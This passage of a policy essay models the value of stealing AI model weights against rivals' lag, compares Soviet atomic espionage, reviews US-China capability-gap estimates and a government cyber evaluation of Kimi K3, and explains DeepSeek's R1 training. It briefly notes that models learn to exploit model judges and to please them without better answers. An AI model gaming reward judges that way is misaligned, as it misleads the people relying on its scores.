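| 18 months | 16 | 13 | 10 |

### Short lags and long lags

Theft is redundant when t + a is at least G, because by then the rival has its own equivalent. The sceptics expect G to fall until this is true, even without better security. Companies that guard their weights are trying to raise t.

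Each month of delay shortens the thief's head start by one month, whatever the lag, until the head start reaches zero. The first months of delay are therefore as useful with a short lag as with a long one, but later months add nothing. With a lag of four months, security that holds for two extra months eliminates the head start, which helps a company that cannot expect to keep a major state out for long. But a two-month head start is small, and preventing it may not justify much expense.

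A company has to choose its security before it knows the lag. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be four months or eighteen. A two-month delay sets the thief back two months in both cases. A six-month delay sets the thief back two months in one case and six in the other, or four on average, so the extra four months of delay set the thief back only two more months on average.

Policies that lengthen the rival's lag, such as export controls on chips or a crackdown on distillation, make weight security more valuable. Under the formula, the developer's lead over a thief lasts until month t + a or month G, whichever comes sooner. In the eight-month example, that lead is two months. If a government's policies stretch the rival's lag to eighteen months and the rival still steals the weights in month one, the lead is still two months, and the thief's head start grows from six months to sixteen.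 Longer lags therefore don't hold back a successful thief unless the policies also slow the thief's use of the stolen model, which raises a as well as G.

The timing of a theft is uncertain. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that spies have a one-in-five chance of getting the weights in any month, and that better security cuts this to one in twenty. Adaptation again takes a month, and a theft that comes too late, or never, counts as a head start of zero. With a lag of eight months, better security reduces the average head start from about three months to about one. With a lag of eighteen months, it reduces the average from about twelve months to a little over five. With a lag of four months, the average is only about half a month even without better security, which reduces it by less than two weeks.

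### Which lag to count

G has to include the months in which a company uses a model internally before releasing it, because a thief can steal the model before its launch. Suppose a developer keeps a finished model in-house for four months and a rival matches it four months after its release. The lag is eight months, and a prompt theft gives a head start of six. Counting only from the release would give a lag of four months and a head start of two.

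Outsiders seldom know when a company finished a model, so public comparisons tend to start at the release. By mtslive's dates, for example, Kimi K3 came a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos but about five months after Mythos finished pretraining. If stealing and adapting the weights take a month each, the thief's head start is about three months counting from the end of pretraining and just over one month counting from the announcement. The three-month figure may be slightly too high, since Anthropic still had post-training to do.

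The lag also depends on who the thief is. For a leading Chinese laboratory, it is the time the laboratory would take to train an equal model. For a criminal group or a small state, which cannot train one, it is the time until someone publishes the weights of an equal model. Suppose the Chinese laboratory catches up in month six and publishes in month eight. If theft and adaptation take a month each, the laboratory gains four months by stealing the leader's model, and the criminal group gains six. If the laboratory kept its weights private and no one else published an equal model until month eighteen, the criminal group would gain sixteen months.

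But weaker thieves are also easier to keep out. Security at RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates, could put t beyond G for the criminal group but barely slow a major state. The groups that would gain the most months from a theft are generally the least able to carry one out, though a state could pass the weights on to them.

A thief who only wants to sell access to the model loses the head start when the developer begins selling access itself. Banerjee sees no profit in such sales, except possibly when the stolen model is unreleased, and assumes that the developer would then respond by releasing its best model.

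### What the formula leaves out

The relevant value of G depends on which ability the thief wants, because a rival may match some abilities sooner than others. A rival might match a model's general test scores in month six but its skill at finding software flaws only in month ten. If theft and adaptation take a month each, a thief who wants a general assistant has a head start of four months, and one who wants to find software flaws has eight.

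The formula also assumes that the thief has enough chips to run the model at a useful scale and that every month is equally valuable, but either assumption could be wrong.

Adaptation time isn't fixed either. A thief who expects to succeed eventually can use the wait to prepare software and staff. Suppose a rival with an eight-month lag would need three months to adapt weights stolen in month one, giving it a four-month head start over catching up on its own. If security delays the theft by three months, but the rival's preparations meanwhile cut its adaptation time to one month, its head start shrinks by only one month, to three. Greenblatt, in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, expects AI systems to speed up adaptation too, which would make a theft more valuable even if the lag stayed the same.

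The formula covers only a single theft. A spy who stays inside a company can take each new model soon after the company finishes it. In the eight-month example, a rival with such a spy would stay about two months behind the leader for as long as the thefts continued, while a rival relying on its own research would stay eight months behind. A stolen model could also be useful long after month G if it speeds up the thief's own research.

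### The Soviet atomic bomb

In the 1940s the Soviet Union ran its own atomic bomb project while stealing secrets from the American project. According to the historian Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a little over 49 months later. The main spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says the first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly.

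Estimates of the time the spies saved start at about a year and a half. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's book, puts the earliest date for a Soviet bomb without espionage at 1951 or 1952, which would mean the spies saved between 17 months and a little over three years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, concluded that four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years.

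The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can put a good number on the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project. Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the spies helped less with that. In *The Khariton version*, Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, produced the first Soviet bomb. Their view is compatible with espionage having saved one or two years, since only a country with able physicists could have built a bomb unaided by 1952.

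G was between 66 and 89 months, counting from the first American test. The theft came before that test, so t was zero or less. The Soviets still needed about 49 months to turn the design into a working bomb, so espionage saved them between 17 and 40 months, or between a quarter and just under half of G. In the invented eight-month case, stealing the weights saved three quarters of G.

Adaptation took so long mainly because the Soviet Union lacked materials and plants. Holloway says that in August 1945 it did not know where it would get its uranium, and that trouble with its first plutonium reactor later delayed it by a year. According to Gordin, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The shortage would presumably have slowed an unaided project about as much as the copied one, so it lengthened both G and a. Khariton recalled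 being told that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year, but it suggests that one haul of material may have mattered almost as much as the spies.

The Soviet leadership caused some of the delay. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. The German army was then advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

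The Soviets stole knowledge, so their case is closer to the theft of algorithmic secrets than to the theft of weights. A rival with a stolen training method must still train a model, just as the Soviets had to find the uranium and build the reactors, whereas weights are the finished product. A thief who takes weights should therefore spend a much smaller share of the lag adapting what they stole than the Soviet Union did. But the lag in AI is also far shorter. Most observers now put Chinese AI developers a few months behind, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the time that spying saved the Soviets.

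The aim of American secrecy about the atomic bomb is a better comparison for delaying the theft of weights. Wellerstein writes that generals such as Groves wanted to make the bomb more expensive for others and to gain time. After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. Wellerstein points out that this argument assumes secrecy was meant to preserve a permanent monopoly.

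The months may have mattered a great deal. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, argues that the early bomb contributed to the Korean War. When Stalin let North Korea invade the South in 1950, he cited the bomb as one of three things that had changed his mind. If an unaided Soviet project would have succeeded only in 1951 or 1952, Stalin would not have had that reason in 1950. Haynes adds that the spies revealed which methods had failed, so the Soviets built their bomb at a fraction of the American cost. The formula does not count that saving. FAS notes, however, that the West did not use its monopoly for risky expansion or a preventive war, so the extra years would have brought it less than some had feared or hoped.

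American officials also tried to forecast the Soviet lag, with poor results. Gordin reports that in the autumn of 1945 Groves gave three different ranges in three months: seven to ten years, five to twenty, and fifteen to twenty. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, or about 1951. Historians now give much the same date for an unaided Soviet bomb, so espionage may explain a good part of Bethe and Seitz's error. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, and Groves seems not to have considered it, though he knew more about the spying than the other forecasters did. People who had said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. In September 1948 the CIA predicted that the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953. It took place eleven months after the prediction.

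## How many months behind the rivals are

Testers estimate the lag, G in the formula, from benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with scored answers) because nobody can observe it directly. They give models from both sides the same benchmarks and look up when an American model first did as well as the best Chinese or open-weight model does now. In 2026 the estimates ranged from about six weeks to about eight months. Even for a single model, Kimi K3, one index gave a gap more than three times as long as another.

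### Putting every model on one scale

No single benchmark stays useful for long. Early models fail almost every problem on a hard test, but a few years later the best models solve nearly all of them, so the scores no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains the statistical method behind the index, item response theory, which comes from testing people.

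Each benchmark has two numbers. Its difficulty, d, is the ability at which a model would score 50 per cent. Its slope, s, measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of ability A should then get

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model of ability 150 scores 50 per cent. A model of ability 158 scores 83 per cent if the benchmark's slope is 0.2, but only 60 per cent if it is 0.05 (both slopes are invented). The steeper benchmark separates the two models better, so it counts for more in estimating their abilities. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models need not have taken the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count.

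By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For open-weight models, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap did not necessarily fall from seven months to four, because the two averages cover different years and different models. The first includes closed Chinese models, and the second includes open American ones.

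The open-weight gap in 2026 was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI counts that gap as a lag of about four months, although OpenAI released the two models more than eight months apart. The frontier moves faster than any one company because Google and Anthropic also release stronger models in between. A rival four months behind the American industry may therefore be further behind when measured by one company's pace.

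Estimates for individual models are rough. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range is wider than the eight-point gap, so an average over many models is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST) use a related method. Both are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one, so a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91 per cent of the time.

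In May 2026, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and pointed out that an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

CAISI uses both public and private benchmarks. Companies cannot train their models on the private problems, but outsiders cannot check those problems or find out whether the choice of tests favoured American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which restricts chip sales to China and so has reasons to like a result in which China is falling behind. CAISI's private results therefore need support from other sources.

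UK AISI's estimate is shorter. According to NDTV, the institute found that leading open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The estimate is based on narrow cybersecurity tasks. Mowshowitz warns that open models compare best with closed ones on short, fairly easy coding problems, and that the benchmark is close to saturation, the point at which every good model scores near the top.

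UK AISI's longer test supports the warning. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model that was already seven months old. So on long tasks, the best open model's lag was at the top of UK AISI's range, and another leading open model's lag was longer.

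### Votes and percentages

The most quoted evidence that China has nearly caught up comes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and a model gains points by beating strong opponents. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which used these ratings, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 (Fortune, 2026). By March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent.

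On Arena's scale, as on CAISI's, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A lead of 39 points therefore means that voters prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons, setting ties aside, while a lead of 300 points means about 85. The narrowing is real, but the 2.7 per cent figure has little meaning because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave voters' choices unchanged but reduce the percentage gap to 1.6.

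People also vote on answers to their own questions, and good models now handle most everyday questions easily. Two models can give equally pleasing answers to these questions but differ greatly on a proof or a day-long programming task. Arena is therefore good evidence of how pleasant a model is to use, which matters commercially, but weak evidence of the abilities a state would steal weights to get.

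Other percentages have the same problem. Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, found that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6 per cent in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had been 9 per cent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent.

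The percentage gap between the leader's and follower's scores shrinks when a test becomes too easy, even if the follower is not catching up. If the leader scores 95 and the follower 90, the gap is about 5 per cent, but the follower still fails twice as many problems. G has to be in months, and we can't convert any of these figures into months without knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising.

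### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world.

Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead," but Mowshowitz objected that the claim rested on Arena alone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the rivalry was becoming a global competition over infrastructure, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarizes reporting in the *South China Morning Post*. That could be true even if the two countries' models are not equal. Fedasiuk thought American export controls had not stopped China's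 AI development but were still slowing it by limiting the country's computing power.

Moonshot did not claim to have caught up. Its own announcement stated that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

scaling01 measured the gap on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of that index, and its makers set the weights by hand. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, which put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The first came out 5.3 months before Kimi K3 and the second 4.4 months before it, so the gap lay between those figures. Smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave about six months.

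Mowshowitz's median guess was also six months, with a minimum of four. He thought the gap was smaller in post-training and larger in pretraining. Greenblatt was pleasantly surprised by the model but judged its pretraining to be about eight months behind. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had recently joined OpenAI, found Kimi K3 about equal to the best public models of early 2026 in long coding sessions. That suggests a gap of roughly four to six months, though Ball works for a competitor.

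These estimates share some evidence, since Mowshowitz also cites the preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. But the people who looked beyond a single leaderboard put Kimi K3 roughly half a year behind. The claim that the lead had vanished depended on tests that all the models near the top already did well on. Mowshowitz lists ten earlier releases, from early 2025 on, that could have prompted the same claim.

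### The joint British and American cyber test

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published the most detailed outside test of Kimi K3, which measured its ability to attack computer systems. They called it preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited them to a selection of tests.

ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code of web pages. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and writing the computer's memory at will, to running any code the attacker likes, which allows the attacker to take over the target.

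Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the last stage, the American models ran their own code in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

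| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks ending in full control (of 41) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, badly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it access. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open, so real attacks would be harder for every model.

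The testers switched off the safeguards around the American models, which would otherwise have blocked many requests. A thief who held the weights could do the same. The test therefore compares what a rival already has with what it would get by stealing, and on this skill it would gain a great deal from the theft.

Schneier and Lohn think open or Chinese models are already close to the frontier at finding software flaws. That may be consistent with these results, because ExploitBench tests what a model can do with a flaw it has been given. A state might find flaws almost as well with an open model and still want a stolen one to turn them into attacks.

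The testers did not convert the difference into months. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than those of other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. But ExploitBench is a public test from a university, so the complaint about CAISI's private benchmarks doesn't explain this gap. One possible reason for the gap is that Kimi K3 learned partly from the answers of American models whose safeguards block advanced hacking questions.

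### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in 2026, same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on public and private tests | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
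| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on benchmark scores | 93 days |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because people use different tests. Companies train for the kinds of problems in popular public benchmarks and choose which results to publish. scaling01 found that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, very long documents or serious mathematics. Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard and mostly unpublished math problems, and it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot also ran every test at Kimi K3's highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol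 would need.

The measured gap depends as much on the range of subjects tested as on secrecy. A rival that concentrates on coding can match the leader there within weeks but remain half a year behind in mathematics or hacking, so an index weighted towards coding shows a shorter gap than one that covers more subjects.

The estimates in the table also leave out the months of internal use, because they all count from the leader's release. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing may add another month to the true gap. The American companies may also have finished models they have not released, in which case rivals are further behind the best existing model than any public comparison can show.

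The size of the gap also depends on when people measure it. Mowshowitz points out that China appears to fall one day further behind each day without a Chinese release, then to catch up suddenly when a new model arrives. People are most eager to measure the gap on release day, when it is shortest. If a rival releases a model every six months and is four months behind on each release day, its gap grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. Because several Chinese companies release at different times, the swings are smaller, but headlines still tend to report the low points.

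For the theft question, the largest discrepancy is between the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Nearly all published figures give the backward gap, which is how long ago the leader was as good as the rival is today. The formula needs the forward gap, which is how long the rival will take to match the leader's newest model. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the forward gap is longer if the leader has just jumped ahead.

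Mythos was such a jump. scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at 161, far above Kimi K3's 155.5, by converting results from Anthropic's own version of the index. If the trend of the best Chinese models continues, they will reach that score on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement of Mythos. Moonshot's trend is steeper, and would take it there by 23 December 2026, about eight and a half months after the announcement. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff first had access, adds almost a month and a half to both gaps.

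A thief who took Mythos in February could therefore have been ahead of Chinese research for ten months to a year, minus the adaptation time. The backward-looking gap for Kimi K3 is about five months, which would suggest half that lead. But the longer figures are forecasts that assume straight trend lines, and they are very uncertain. scaling01's 90 per cent range for the Chinese trend runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

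### The lag in December 2026

The measured gap mostly stayed near four months in the second half of 2026. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind.

In internal discussions in October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies shut off distillation completely, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. The nine-month figure goes back to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. In late November several outlets reported that the gap might grow to nine months, including Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s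 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The nine-month gap is a conditional forecast by a few people, not a measurement. It reached the public second-hand, and how they calculated it is unknown. It still deserves attention, because DeepSeek's researchers know better than outsiders how much they depend on American models and have no obvious reason to exaggerate that dependence among themselves. Their estimate of the present gap also agrees with most outside measurements.

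There are early signs that Chinese AI development is slowing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and expected that new American limits on computing could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

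Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as models three or four times its size. If that holds up in outside tests, Chinese developers may be able to make up for some of the lost computing power.

Under the formula, if the theft happens in month one and adaptation takes a month, increasing the lag from five months to nine would increase the thief's head start from three months to seven.

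tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present gap is a poor guide to the future in any case. Their concern is whether American companies could slow down without China overtaking them, so they ask what the gap would be if they did. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. A lag of four months measures the two together, and it would change if one of them shrank.

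The effect of the latest restrictions will take time to appear in any index. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, and existing centres have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Chinese models that testers compared in 2026 came from companies that still had access to those centres.

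## Reasoning methods copied in months, pretraining scale copied slowly

Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was closer to the American models in post-training than in pretraining, and earlier cases fit that pattern. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics in January 2025, a little over four months later. Chinese companies took 14 months to pass GPT-4, whose strength came mostly from pretraining. That is the longest lag on Epoch AI's index since 2023.

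These two figures exaggerate a real contrast. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, so they spent part of the 14 months building their companies. By the time o1 appeared, DeepSeek had the staff, the chips and a strong model in development.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1 scored better with more of this training and with more time to work on each question. It did not publish the full method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to keep competitors from benefiting from the full text. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly where to put their effort, but they had to figure out the details themselves.

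DeepSeek already had one of the main tools, a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which it had published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in February 2024, seven months before o1. In that paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. It was hard to predict from this modest gain what the same algorithm would do with a much larger model and a much longer training run.

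In November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, and Alibaba released one called QwQ soon after. In December DeepSeek released V3, a general model that answers without long reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek had already used a model of the R1 series to help train V3. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explaining the method.

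V3's pretraining data ended in July 2024, so DeepSeek had presumably planned much of that model before it heard of o1. DeepSeek therefore needed the four months only to add reasoning to a pretrained model it was building anyway. A company without such a model would have needed longer.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, which had only been pretrained. V3 has 671 billion weights in a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into small parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Each token uses only 37 billion weights, so training and inference take much less computation. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of mathematics and code. Its researchers think this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, so that reinforcement learning could strengthen the good ones. Some of the web pages in the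 pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately.

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base. Developers normally begin post-training by having the model imitate good answers. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected human examples would limit what the model could discover. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between fixed markers, and put no other constraint on the reasoning.

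A program scored every attempt. For a math problem, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The science questions were multiple choice, and the logic puzzles also had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. It also didn't use another model to judge the problems it did include, because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit such a judge.

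GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns these rewards into changes in the weights. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gives four answers that earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. More exactly, it adjusts the weights to increase

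average of min(p_i A_i, clip(p_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

Here p_i is the new model's probability of giving answer i divided by the old model's. The clip function keeps p_i within a band, so making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in a single update brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. In the first stage of R1's own reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because a tight one would have discarded too much of what the model could learn from.

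DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If only one of the 16 is correct, that answer's advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will produce at least one correct answer in about 81 per cent of such groups, compared with under 2 per cent for a model that solves it one time in a thousand. GRPO therefore depends on a base model that already solves some hard problems some of the time.

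PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains an additional model, usually about as large as the main one, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so a developer keeps two copies of the model in memory rather than three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO reduced the computing resources needed, but a rival without it could probably have trained a reasoning model too.

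R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in all. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work, using words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. To make a product, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained R1 in four stages:

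1. It had the model imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of these were correct solutions from R1-Zero, which human annotators and V3 had rewritten in a more natural style.
2. It applied GRPO as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate several solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept the correct ones. It trained V3's base on about 600,000 of these solutions and 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.
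4. It applied GRPO again for 1,700 steps. In the last 400, it added everyday requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and safety. It kept this part short because longer training taught R1 to please the judges without giving better answers.

The paper compared R1 with o1 and also gave scores for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and V3:

| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
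| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider (practical programming) | 16.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and programming contests, the kinds of problem DeepSeek had trained it on. It scored 17 points lower than o1 on a test of obscure facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining. GPT-4o had led V3 by 13 points on the same test, so DeepSeek's post-training closed the gap in reasoning but not the gap in knowledge.

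### Why the method spread so fast

OpenAI's announcement showed that the approach worked, which had been the biggest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, since once one laboratory succeeds, the others realise that they can too and put much more effort into it. Several laboratories followed o1 within months. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

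Automatic checking also made o1 easier to copy. A company needed hard questions with known answers, a program to check the model's answers, and chips, but not thousands of experts to write out example solutions. DeepSeek's researchers list all three requirements as the keys to their result. They said that scaling up this kind of training remained an unsolved problem for writing or open-ended advice, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

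The final training runs also used far less compute than pretraining. V3's whole training took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which post-training took only 5,000. Training R1-Zero, creating the supervised data and training R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of V3's total. R1-Zero trained for 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 for about 80 hours on the same number.

DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes V3, which cost $5.576 million at the same price, and DeepSeek's earlier trials on a 30-billion-weight model. The V3 figure excludes all the earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. Neither figure includes salaries. Such research is expensive even for companies that can copy published methods. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments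 than for final training runs.

Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about 4×10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications) and, more speculatively, that o1's took 4×10²⁵. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that o1's post-training used relatively little compute, so most of the tenfold difference is in pretraining. DeepSeek copied the reasoning method without matching o1's pretraining scale, and the table above suggests that R1 has weaker factual knowledge as a result.

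### Pretraining at scale

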